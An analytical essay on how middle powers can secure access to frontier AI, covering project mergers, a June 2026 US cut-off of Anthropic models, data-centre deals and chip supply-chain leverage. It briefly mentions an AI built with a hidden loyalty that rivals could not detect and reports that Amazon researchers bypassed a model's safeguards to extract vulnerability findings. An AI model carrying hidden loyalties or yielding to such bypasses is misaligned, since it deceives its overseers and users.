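Merging Western AI projects into one could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling compute might give the West a longer lead, and so more time to pause before the most dangerous step. But China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal American models. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause. The effect on security is uncertain too, because a single project would have more money and fewer systems to protect but would be a more tempting target.

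The effect on power is clearer. A single project would control more resources and work more closely with the US government, and no Western competitor would have the expertise to notice if someone had built a hidden loyalty into its AI. Other countries would have to deal with one supplier instead of several. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, but it could later reverse that policy without the risk of losing customers to a competitor.

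Forethought is very unsure whether a merger would be good or bad, but leans against one because it would concentrate power. The race models can't settle the question because they include the risk of accidents but not the risk of tyranny, so their results favour having fewer developers. Even if accidents were the only concern, the case for merging would be weaker than it looks, because China would remain a rival. Someone who thinks losing control of AI is very likely could still reasonably prefer a single project, but would have to explain how anyone could stop that project from abusing its power.

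### More developers or more overseers

The disagreement narrows once we distinguish developers from overseers. Each new developer can make a disastrous mistake alone, whereas adding an overseer that can inspect models and refuse their release means developers need one more group's agreement.

Suppose five developers can each act alone, and each independently has a 5% chance of making a grave misjudgement. The risk that at least one acts on such a misjudgement is 23%, and a sixth developer raises it to 26%. If each of the original five instead needs the consent of a separate overseer that is just as fallible, the risk falls to about 1.2%. It falls only to 12% if each overseer relies on the same advice as its developer half the time. If one developer escapes oversight, the risk is nearly 6% even when all the errors are independent. Overseers would also block some good models, which might matter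 a great deal to people waiting for a new medicine.

A middle power that built its own frontier model would mostly be adding one more developer to a field that already has many. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of the industry's supply chain, counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, 79 by Chinese organisations and 68 by American ones, though its definition of "frontier" must be generous. One more developer might therefore make little difference to the race, for better or worse. The best argument for building a model is that a cautious public project could make other developers more careful, and that people who have built a model are better at inspecting one. The project would still need to avoid cutting corners when it fell behind.

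Overseers face competitive pressure too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that countries may be reluctant to adopt safety measures that slow their own AI development if they think others won't do the same. A government that hopes to attract a company's data centre may not want to block that company's next model.

For now, most middle powers neither develop frontier AI nor oversee the companies that do. They can ban a model at home, but the company can release it everywhere else. To oversee frontier developers, they would need experts who can evaluate models independently, and they would need to supply something that those developers or the developers' home governments could not easily do without.

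## How can countries without frontier models secure access to them?

A country that does not build frontier models has to get them from companies that do, and the leading companies are American. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut off access by sending a single letter.

### The cut-off of June 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Attackers could use the same skill, so Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anton Leicht writes in *Cut Off* (2026) that officials in allied capitals searched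 the list of named partners and found only American corporations.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. It chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* names fourteen of the countries, citing the Financial Times. They include Australia, Italy and South Korea, which have no major publicly known AI chip cluster, but not the UAE, which has invested heavily in data centres. The list is incomplete, but a country could evidently be included without hosting much compute.

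A week later Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive covering both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using them, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter. The order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

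The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that these vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), officials complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests.

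OpenAI came under pressure too. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to around 20 government-approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said the company was limiting the release at the government's request, and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. But the request came two weeks after the same government's order to Anthropic, so it must have been hard to refuse.

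On the same day, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, after two weeks of what Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* called intense daily talks. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers around the world could use it again the next day. Mythos 5 at first returned only for some American organisations, while Anthropic and the government were still discussing access for foreign partners. Techzine reported that some early users had kept access to Mythos throughout, but that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had lost its invitation before it could use the model. By late October the government had removed its restrictions on both companies.

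The public cut-off lasted less than three weeks and probably did little damage. Fable 5 was only three days old, so few customers could have depended on it yet, and Anthropic's older models kept working. The episode is therefore a poor guide to the damage a long cut-off would do, but it does show who makes the decision. British users lost access even though the UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

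The next cut-off could be worse for foreigners. American customers also lost access in June, which gave them a reason to press for its return. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says that developers and their customers now have to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If developers start checking, Washington could cut off foreigners alone, with less opposition at home.

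### Why access may tighten again

Leicht, a Carnegie Endowment fellow who writes about middle powers, predicted before the directive that access to frontier AI would soon become scarce and selective. The first of his three reasons is security. A developer with a dangerous model can give it to defenders first, then to customers it has checked, and to everyone else only when better models exist. Governments may make this voluntary practice mandatory. Intelligence agencies have their own motive, because those that rely on undisclosed software flaws would want to know which ones a new model can find before anyone fixes them.

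Developers also want to prevent distillation, or training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. If rivals can copy a model within six months, its developer has six months to earn back what it cost. Developers can make copying harder by checking customers more closely and selling to fewer of them.

Scarce compute also means that a large market gives a country less bargaining power over AI than over ordinary software. Selling one more copy of a word processor costs almost nothing, but every answer from an AI model uses chips. Anthropic was so short of chips in the spring that it was looking for spare capacity at its rival xAI. During a shortage, a new customer in Belgium may displace one in Texas, and Leicht can imagine Washington giving American companies first claim. Falling prices would not solve this, because last year's model gets cheaper while the newest one keeps getting more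 expensive.

Leicht also expects the US government to use access as a bargaining chip in unrelated disputes, since the Trump administration already mixes trade, intelligence and technology in its negotiations. The June directive does not confirm this, because the government cited security and relented after Anthropic changed its safeguards. Leicht's prediction about security restrictions did come true within weeks.

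The main reply is that open-weight models will make such restrictions pointless. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door*, a newsletter article from May, argues that Anthropic's restrictions work only while Mythos is well ahead of the best open-weight model, and that this lead was shrinking every month. Anthropic itself expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for open-weight models. But Anthropic describes this as a routine task, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K2.7 could replace Mythos 5 for harder ones.

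Leicht and his critics can both be right. Each restricted model loses its advantage within months, but by then developers have built a better one, so a country that always waits for the open-weight version stays behind. This is most dangerous in cyber defence. Attackers can download an open-weight model on the same day as defenders, so a country that waits doesn't get the head start that Project Glasswing gave its partners.

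### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much a country should give up for access depends on how fast frontier models improve and how large the frontier premium is. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a Carnegie article, combines these two variables into four scenarios.

"Chokepoint World" is a scenario that combines fast progress with a large premium. More compute keeps producing much better models, developers learn to prevent distillation, and export controls help the United States stay ahead in chips. Washington then has the motive and the means to keep the best systems for itself and a few others. For some middle powers, the best protection may be a position in the supply chain that American developers depend on, or some other tie that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

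Of the other three scenarios, "Tiered Access" seems to fit slow progress with a large premium, "Transform or Die" fast progress with a small one, and "Adopt for Advantage" slow progress with a small one. The two variables suggest a sensible strategy for each scenario, but the strategies below are inferences, not Carnegie's advice.

If progress is slow but the premium is large, a long contract for a high tier of access is valuable, because the model it covers will stay useful for years. A patient country might also have time to catch up. If progress is fast and the premium is small, almost everyone gets powerful AI at about the same time. Access is easy, and the danger is that institutions adapt too slowly, so money is better spent on retraining workers and protecting networks. If progress is slow and the premium is small, AI is much like earlier business software. Countries gain by using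 it well and can take their time choosing suppliers.

Winter-Levy and colleagues point out that the variables are linked, since heavy spending on compute could both speed up progress and lengthen the leader's lead. The world could also move from one scenario to another. The premium also depends on the task. A ministry that wants help drafting letters already has good, cheap options, while the agency that defends its network may badly need the best model available. Most countries might therefore need assured frontier access for only a few purposes, which would make that access easier to negotiate.

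Governments have to act before they know which scenario they are in. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise them to keep their options open and to look for leverage at chokepoints, which would help in almost every scenario and most of all in the dangerous ones. They cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a bet that paid off. The full payoff took decades, though, and a government that starts now may not have that long.

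### Data centres in exchange for access

Leicht's most concrete proposal is an access deal. The host country offers an American company good terms for building a data centre, such as cheap or guaranteed electricity, and in return the company signs a contract to always provide frontier models. If the company breaks the contract, the host cuts off the power, leaving the company with an expensive, useless building. If the US government tries to force the company to break the contract, Leicht expects American technology companies with money invested abroad to lobby against the order.

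Fast approval may attract data centres more than cheap electricity does. In the financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a year's delay hurts a data centre more than a doubling of power prices or the loss of typical American state tax incentives, which are worth $338 million to a 100-megawatt site. Cheaper land or labour changes little, because chips and servers make up most of the investment and cost about the same everywhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore advise governments to offer faster approval to projects that meet conditions, rather than subsidise a lucrative industry.

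Access could be one of those conditions. If Germany built 18 months faster, matching the United States, the time saved would be worth roughly $800 million to a company for each 100-megawatt site, at little cost to taxpayers. This estimate is rough because it uses the American rate of about $550 million for each year saved, although revenues and taxes differ between the two countries, and because the model relies on public data about a secretive industry.

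Many governments would struggle to build that quickly. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for large AI computing centres, but a year later nobody had started building. OpenAI powered up the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months. Colt, a data-centre company, opened a smaller site in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

A host that does deliver could still lose access if Washington ordered a cut-off. Anthropic obeyed the June directive even though it had to withdraw its newest product from all its paying customers. An access contract would not have protected it from criminal penalties, and contracts usually release a party from obligations that the law forbids it to meet. The talks that followed suggest that a company with a lot to lose can help shorten a cut-off, but Anthropic could not prevent one.

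The threat to cut the power is also weaker than it looks, because most of the investment is in chips and servers, which companies replace every three to six years anyway and could move elsewhere. The host could keep the chips in the country by force and run open-weight models on them. That would protect its access to AI, but it would also mean seizing an American company's property, and few companies would build there again.

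The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects the whole approach in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). She argues that tying European industry to American AI companies will only deepen those companies' hold over Europe, and she objects to offering permits, subsidies and tax breaks in exchange. Her objection to subsidies is strong, since the host would spend money on a promise that Washington could cancel. It has less force when the host only has to speed up a slow planning process that it had good reason to fix anyway.

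Forethought suggests a broader bargain, in which democracies such as Britain and Japan would help the United States beat China in return for continued access to frontier AI and military technology. It admits that securing this reward is the hard part. The United States would need its allies less once it had won, so they would have to receive the benefits while they were still helping.

These deals could affect how fast AI develops without giving the host any say over what companies build. Leicht wants many more data centres to relieve the shortage of compute, but some of that compute could go into training more powerful models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say they want democracies to host a larger share of AI infrastructure, rather than to speed up construction overall. A host could in principle demand safety conditions as well as access, but the company could then look for a less demanding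 country.

### Import contracts and shares

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht advises treating frontier AI like a vital import. Most foreign users now have ordinary subscriptions, and the young companies that sell them often change the prices and terms. Leicht wants governments to negotiate framework agreements that cover their own use and set minimum guarantees for private companies. He considers the UK–US Tech Prosperity Deal the closest existing example, though it has stalled.

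The contracts should protect against problems ranging from higher prices to rationed access when compute is short. If prices rise, a country needs software that lets it switch between companies' models. Governments can't stockpile AI services as they do oil, so Leicht recommends buying from several suppliers whose data centres are in different countries, and building some compute at home.

Using several American suppliers protects a country much less against US government restrictions than against the failure of individual suppliers. Suppose each of three American suppliers has a 10% chance of failing in a given year for reasons of its own, such as a chip shortage. The chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If there is also a 5% chance that the government restricts all three, the country's risk of losing access to all of them rises to about 5%, and adding a fourth American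 supplier would barely change that. In June the government restricted the newest models of two leading developers within two weeks.

Leicht accepts that nobody can remove the risk of a complete cut-off. For national-security work, he recommends secure data centres at home, under special contracts with developers. He also recommends keeping a less advanced allied developer, such as France's Mistral, as a shared reserve. But he warns governments not to force companies and officials to use the reserve in the meantime, joking that French civil servants fail to log in to the state's substitute for Zoom and phone each other instead.

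The most protective contract would put a copy of a frontier model in a data centre that the importing country controls, where the developer could not easily switch it off. For the same reason, developers and the US government would be reluctant to agree, especially since a thief who copied the parameters could run the model anywhere. Lutnick's licences also covered transfers within foreign countries, so the US government might claim authority over copies already abroad. A defence ministry might ignore such a claim in an emergency, but a bank with American customers probably would not.

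Governments can also buy shares in AI companies. A minority holding is mainly insurance against becoming poorer. If AI shifted income from Canadian workers to the owners of American companies, a Canadian public fund that held shares in those companies would recover some of it. But shares do not secure access, because a company has to obey a legal order whoever owns it, and Washington could freeze foreign holdings in a serious dispute. Shares also bring little influence. Anthropic's founders can outvote all its other shareholders on general matters, and the US government can block foreign investments that it considers a threat to national security.

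### Fast adoption and open-weight fallbacks

In *The Race Worth Winning* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), Anton Leicht and Dean Ball recommend that middle powers compete at using AI instead of building it. They expect AI to upend every country's economic and industrial plans, and possibly to change how well states can govern and defend themselves. Countries that adopt AI quickly could gain a great deal from models that others paid to develop.

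Adopting AI gives a country little influence over what developers build, beyond the influence any large group of customers has. It also makes a cut-off more damaging. Suppose AI raises a country's output by 5% with frontier models and by 4% with the best open-weight ones. If the country can switch to the open-weight models immediately, it loses about 1% of output while the cut-off lasts. If it has no fallback, it loses the whole 5%. A tested fallback would therefore prevent most of the damage, whatever Washington decided, as long as frontier models added only slightly more output than open-weight ones.

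Leicht doubts that it will stay small. In *Cut Off*, published three months after his report with Ball, he criticises middle powers that plan to rely on good-enough models. *Import Imperatives* explains why they might need the best ones. Companies with weaker AI could lose to foreign competitors, officials could receive more AI-written legal challenges and applications than they can handle, and attackers could overwhelm countries with weaker defences.

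The point about defence is convincing, but the one about companies is less so. Leicht gives the example of high-frequency trading, where firms pay enormous sums to act microseconds sooner. Most businesses don't compete like that, and many succeed with second-best tools because they know their customers or have good staff.

To use an open-weight model as a fallback, a country has to store the model's parameters, adapt its own software, and practise switching in advance. It also needs enough chips to run the model for everyone who would depend on it, and American companies own most of the world's supply. The US government could order an American cloud company to stop serving foreign customers even if the data centre were in their country, so at least some of the chips would have to belong to someone Washington could not easily command.

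Storing a copy of an open-weight model is the surest protection against a short cut-off, because no government can recall the copy. During a longer cut-off, the copy would fall further behind the frontier. The country might be able to keep replacing it with new open-weight models, but Leicht warns that Chinese developers may stop publishing their best work once other countries have come to rely on it. Better protection against distillation could also slow those developers down. If the United States restricted chips as well as models, the country would also struggle to replace worn-out hardware.

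### Buying from China

A country that fears an American cut-off could buy AI services from China instead, but Beijing could cut those off too. Leicht thinks American allies should keep the United States as their main supplier even if China began a competitive export programme, though he accepts that some countries will do well by playing the two against each other.

China may not have enough compute to serve large foreign economies as well as its own. Foreign customers could run Chinese open-weight models themselves, but mostly on American-designed chips. American rules also cover some chip-making equipment produced abroad with American technology, as Brookings notes, so the United States could still restrict supplies to a country that turned to China. Japan and South Korea, which rely on American troops for their defence, would risk more by turning to China than India or Brazil would. A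 Chinese model could also secretly serve interests other than its users'.

Buying from China does not give a country a say in how Chinese developers train their models either. Threatening to switch to Chinese models might be more useful, because American companies and officials have a reason to offer better terms to a customer who could leave. But the threat works only if Chinese models are nearly as good, and in that case losing access to American models would do limited harm. In Chokepoint World, where access matters most, Chinese models would be far behind and Washington could ignore the threat. A middle power would then need to control something that American developers could not replace, such as the machines used to make their chips.

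## How much bargaining power do chip, machine and material suppliers have?

An AI chip starts as quartz and usually ends up in an American data centre, passing through several countries that build no frontier models. At some steps, companies in those countries have no real competitors, so Winter-Levy and colleagues advise middle powers to look for leverage there.

### From quartz to data centre

Refiners first turn the quartz into extremely pure silicon. China produces the most raw silicon, but Germany and South Korea purified about 69% of the silicon for China, according to *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026). Wafer makers, the largest of which are Japanese, slice the silicon into thin discs.

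A chip factory then prints circuits on each wafer, layer by layer. It coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that hardens or softens where light hits it, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto this coating. The factory washes away the soft parts, etches the pattern into the wafer and starts the next layer. Finally, a packaging plant mounts each processor next to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy.

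The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed to print a chip's finest layers. *Challenges to Chokepoints* explains why these machines are so hard to copy. Inside each one, a laser from the German company Trumpf hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second, twice each, and heats them to about 220,000°C so that they give off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors that only Germany's Zeiss can make. ASML began investing in EUV around 1996, and chipmakers did not use it for mass production until about 2019. For coarser layers, chipmakers use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. ASML dominates the most advanced type, immersion machines, but Japan's Nikon also makes them.

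Japan is strongest in materials. Three Japanese companies (Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical) sell about 90% of the world's EUV photoresist, according to Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era*. The market research firm TrendForce cites a Taiwanese newspaper's estimate of 95% for Japan's share. SemiAnalysis' *Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, JSR Battle* put Tokyo Electron's share of the machines that apply and develop EUV resist at 100%, though that figure is several years old.

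Taiwan's TSMC had 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking business in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure covers all chips, and TSMC's share of leading AI chips is higher. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that TSMC's rivals Intel and Samsung released 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, before TSMC did. But those were laptop and phone processors, and moving a large AI processor to another company's factory means redesigning it. Advanced factories were also already short of capacity, as TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports.

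Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, supplied roughly four-fifths of the world's HBM in 2025, and the American company Micron supplied nearly all the rest.

The replacement times in the table are rough guesses at how long others would take to replace most of the supply, based on how long similar machines, materials and factories have taken in the past.

| Step | Main suppliers | Their share | Time to replace | Ties to the United States |
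|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, with Zeiss and Trumpf | 100% | 10 years or more | Light source built in San Diego; US technology licence |
| DUV immersion machines | ASML, Nikon | Nearly all | 3–7 years | American parts and software |
| EUV photoresist | Three Japanese companies | About 90% | 2–5 years | Few American parts; Japan relies on US defence |
| Machines that apply EUV resist | Tokyo Electron | About 100% (older figure) | 3–5 years | American parts and software |
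| Making the processors | TSMC | Almost all leading AI chips | 5 years or more | American tools and design software; Taiwan relies on US support |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | About 80% | 2–4 years | American tools and design software; South Korea relies on US defence |

### American parts and American law

ASML is a Dutch company, but its monopoly on EUV machines depends partly on the United States. Dylan points out that ASML makes the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and that its subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego. ASML's tools for finding defects come from San Jose, and the EUV machines contain chips that American companies designed with American software.

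These connections expose ASML to the foreign direct product rule, which lets the US Commerce Department control goods made abroad with American technology or software. Separate rules cover foreign goods that contain American parts. Normally they don't apply if controlled American content makes up less than a set share of the product's value, usually 25%, but the US government can lower that share to zero.

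The US government can use these rules to forbid sales, but not to make ASML deliver a machine to Intel. It could also stop the light sources from leaving San Diego, which would prevent ASML from finishing any more EUV machines. That would hurt American chipmakers too, so neither government could cut the other off without harming its own country. Photoresist contains less American technology, so Washington would probably find it harder to control through these rules.

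### Weaponised interdependence

In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran and threatened to punish foreign companies that broke them, including some with no presence in America. European governments protested. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why the United States had so much power over companies outside its borders.

Farrell and Newman argue that large networks tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other points. Earlier scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had expected global networks to spread power, because everyone would come to depend on everyone else. A government with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off from the network, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, it needs legal power over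 the companies that run the hub and domestic institutions suited to giving such orders. The United States and its allies could do both with the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers. On the internet, the United States could collect information but lacked the institutions to demand that other countries be cut off.

The Netherlands looks powerful by this test because it has authority over ASML and a licensing system to control the company's exports. ASML also says it can account for every EUV machine through remote monitoring (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*).

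The banking case is less encouraging for the Dutch, though. SWIFT, which runs the messaging system, is a Belgian company, and the EU opposed the new sanctions on Iran. SWIFT still disconnected Iranian banks in November 2018 under American pressure, because its member banks needed access to the dollar. ASML similarly depends on its American suppliers.

### Installed chips keep running

When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, foreign users lost access to them almost at once. A country that stops exporting chips or machines can't cut off its customers as quickly, because they keep what they have already bought.

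Suppose a leading developer has 100 units of compute and expects to have 200 in a year. If deliveries of new chips stop completely and nothing breaks, it will still have 100 units at the end of the year, half of what it expected. If it had planned to keep doubling, it will have a quarter of the expected amount after two years and an eighth after three. Worn-out chips would make little difference at first, because a developer that has doubled its compute every year bought half of it in the past 12 months, and only about 6% of it is more than four years old.

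Stopping exports of lithography machines would take longer to matter. If chipmakers had 300 EUV machines and expected 60 more in the next year, losing those deliveries would leave them with 83% of the machines they had planned for, and they could protect AI chips by making fewer phone processors. Chips also spend months in production, so the effect would reach data centres even later. These numbers are illustrative but realistic in size, since ASML's *Annual Report 2025* records sales of 48 EUV machines that year and 44 the year before.

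Withholding maintenance would work faster. ASML's engineers work on site with its customers' machines, and services and upgrades made up a quarter of its €32.7 billion in 2025 sales. Withholding photoresist might be faster still, because factories use it every day and can't store it for long.

A slow cut-off gives governments time to reach a settlement. Investors might also panic well before any data centre ran short of chips, because the value of AI companies depends on expected growth. But if the United States and a supplier country cut each other off on the same day, the supplier would lose access to frontier models long before the lack of new chips affected American developers. A halt that affected all developers equally would also leave the leading developer ahead.

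### Japan and South Korea, 2019

In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of three materials to South Korea, including EUV photoresist and the hydrogen fluoride that chipmakers use for etching and cleaning. Exporters now had to apply for individual licences, which could take up to 90 days. Japan cited security, but the controls came after South Korea's supreme court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had used as forced labour before 1945.

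Korean chip factories kept running. Japan continued to grant licences, and chipmakers drew on their stocks and bought some photoresist from a partly Japanese-owned plant in Belgium. Korean companies learned to make purer hydrogen fluoride, and Korea's imports of it from Japan fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2020. Photoresist was harder to replace, and Korea still bought most of it from Japan. Liu cites the episode as a case of coercion that led its target to build up its own industry.

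Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, after a new South Korean president agreed to compensate the victims through a Korean fund. South Korea made most of the concessions in the original dispute, but only after nearly four years and a change of government. The new president also had other reasons to want better relations, including the threat from North Korea. In the meantime, Japan's hydrogen fluoride makers lost much of an important market.

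### American pressure on the Netherlands and Japan

According to Bocconi University's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, the Dutch government approved the export of an EUV machine to China in 2018, and American officials began pressing it to reverse the decision. The Dutch withdrew the licence in 2019, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House.

The United States and the Netherlands then had a longer negotiation over DUV immersion machines, and Dylan interviewed former senior officials from both governments about it. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of 11 types of its own chipmaking equipment, which one American official called a "down payment" to persuade allies. The two governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023. The Dutch introduced controls that June, and Japan restricted 23 types of equipment in July.

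The Dutch then issued licences that let ASML keep shipping some of the restricted machines until January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales doubled to 29% in 2023. The Dutch revoked licences soon after the Americans found out. In October 2023 the United States also claimed authority over less advanced ASML machines bound for advanced Chinese factories if they had any American content. The Dutch adopted matching controls in September 2024.

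Dylan doubts that the Dutch had leverage, even though Washington accepted costs for its own companies and waited months for the Dutch to act. The two sides had agreed the timetable in advance, and the United States would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected this to hold back Chinese chipmaking. Washington could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start. Former American officials said they didn't mainly because they valued the alliance. Some also worried that allies would redesign their products without American parts, but none mentioned fearing Dutch retaliation.

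Former officials may remember being braver than they were. They also all served an administration that had promised to repair alliances. If goodwill held Washington back, the Dutch have less protection against a president who cares less about allies.

The controls also did not stop China from buying ASML's systems. China bought 33% of the systems ASML sold in 2025, down from 41% in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*.

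### Nexperia, 2025

On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. It said it feared the company's technology and production would leave Europe. A day earlier, the United States had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, which brought Nexperia under them.

Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that have nothing to do with frontier AI, but carmakers need them in huge numbers. It made many of them in Europe and sent most of those to China for packaging. Within a week, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Carmakers soon ran short, and Honda had to cut production in North America. Other companies sell similar chips, but carmakers need months to test and approve a replacement.

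At the end of October, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce. The United States suspended its new rule for a year, China began to allow exports again, and the Dutch suspended their order on 19 November. The Dutch did not lose everything, because a Dutch court had separately removed Nexperia's Chinese chief executive from his post. Still, their government gave way within two months, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing had eased the crisis. China had blocked exports from a low-tech packaging plant, which worked much faster than a ban on lithography machines would have, because car factories use chips every day and keep few in reserve.

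### The MATCH Act, 2026

The Dutch are now in another dispute with Washington, over a bill in Congress called the MATCH Act. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they refused, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

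According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. But AI demand has made the company less dependent on China, which it expects to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from nearly a third in 2025. Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, reports that ASML's third-quarter profit rose to €5 billion from €2.1 billion a year earlier. Stanciuc relays a warning from ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, that restrictions would make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. Dassen has an obvious interest in that argument, but what happened to Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports supports it.

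The Dutch trade minister told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", though he also said the cabinet was preparing for the MATCH Act to pass. Dutch members of parliament warned American lawmakers in a letter that the bill could damage the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced his own appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026). Casteels observed that in the summer the Dutch had likewise sent a delegation to lobby against the bill instead of applying pressure of their own.

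Their lobbying has not stopped the bill. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled his support for a set of chip export measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that the chair's approval was the last needed to attach the MATCH Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. An earlier version of the measures would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for American permission. Dutch lobbying may have helped, though American companies that sell similar equipment had reasons to want the same change.

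### Who needs whom more?

Some analysts still think the suppliers have strong bargaining power. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* argues that the United States does not control the most important lever in its contest with China. According to Casteels, Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of the Brussels think tank Bruegel similarly argue that Europe has leverage because Washington needs Dutch cooperation against China. *Managing dual use technology in an era of great power competition* supports their premise, arguing that the United States needs allies to enforce its controls because no single country owns every step of chip production.

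This argument is strongest where China is the target. According to TrendForce, China depends almost entirely on Japan for the photoresist used with the more advanced DUV machines. China has also never been able to buy an EUV machine from ASML. But the Netherlands and Japan have mostly used this power as Washington wanted, and the foreign direct product rule lets Washington act if they stop.

Leverage over the United States itself is harder to find. Dylan proposes three conditions for it: the leading power cannot replace what the supplier sells, it would lose more from a cut-off than the supplier would, and the supplier can survive retaliation for long enough.

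EUV machines easily meet the condition that the supply be hard to replace. It is less clear which side would lose more from a cutoff. American technology companies would probably lose more money in total, but ASML matters far more to the Dutch economy than any one company does to the American economy. ASML also could not make up the lost sales in Europe, which Casteels notes accounted for less than 1% of its sales in 2025.

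Retaliation is the biggest obstacle. Leicht told the podcast host Tom Reed that Washington could respond to middle powers' AI projects with tariffs, by withholding intelligence or by reducing its support for Ukraine. He doesn't think any clever AI policy could solve that problem. Taiwan is the extreme case. The United States would struggle more without TSMC than without almost any other foreign company, but Taiwan needs American support against a possible Chinese attack. Japan and South Korea are in a similar but less extreme position.

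A further difficulty is that a government can't use a chokepoint without help from the company that controls it. In the Dutch case, one American official told Dylan that ASML's chief executive had responded to criticism by blaming his own government. guywj adds in *The Limits of Leverage* that forcing national champions into such disputes could discourage people from founding companies in the country.

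Brookings accepts that the American technology industry depends on European, Japanese and Korean suppliers, but warns that using their products to apply pressure would provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It sees mutual dependence as a reason for all sides to show restraint. Leicht likewise hopes that control of bottlenecks will create "some minimal mutual dependency", a much smaller aim than forcing Washington to change its policies.

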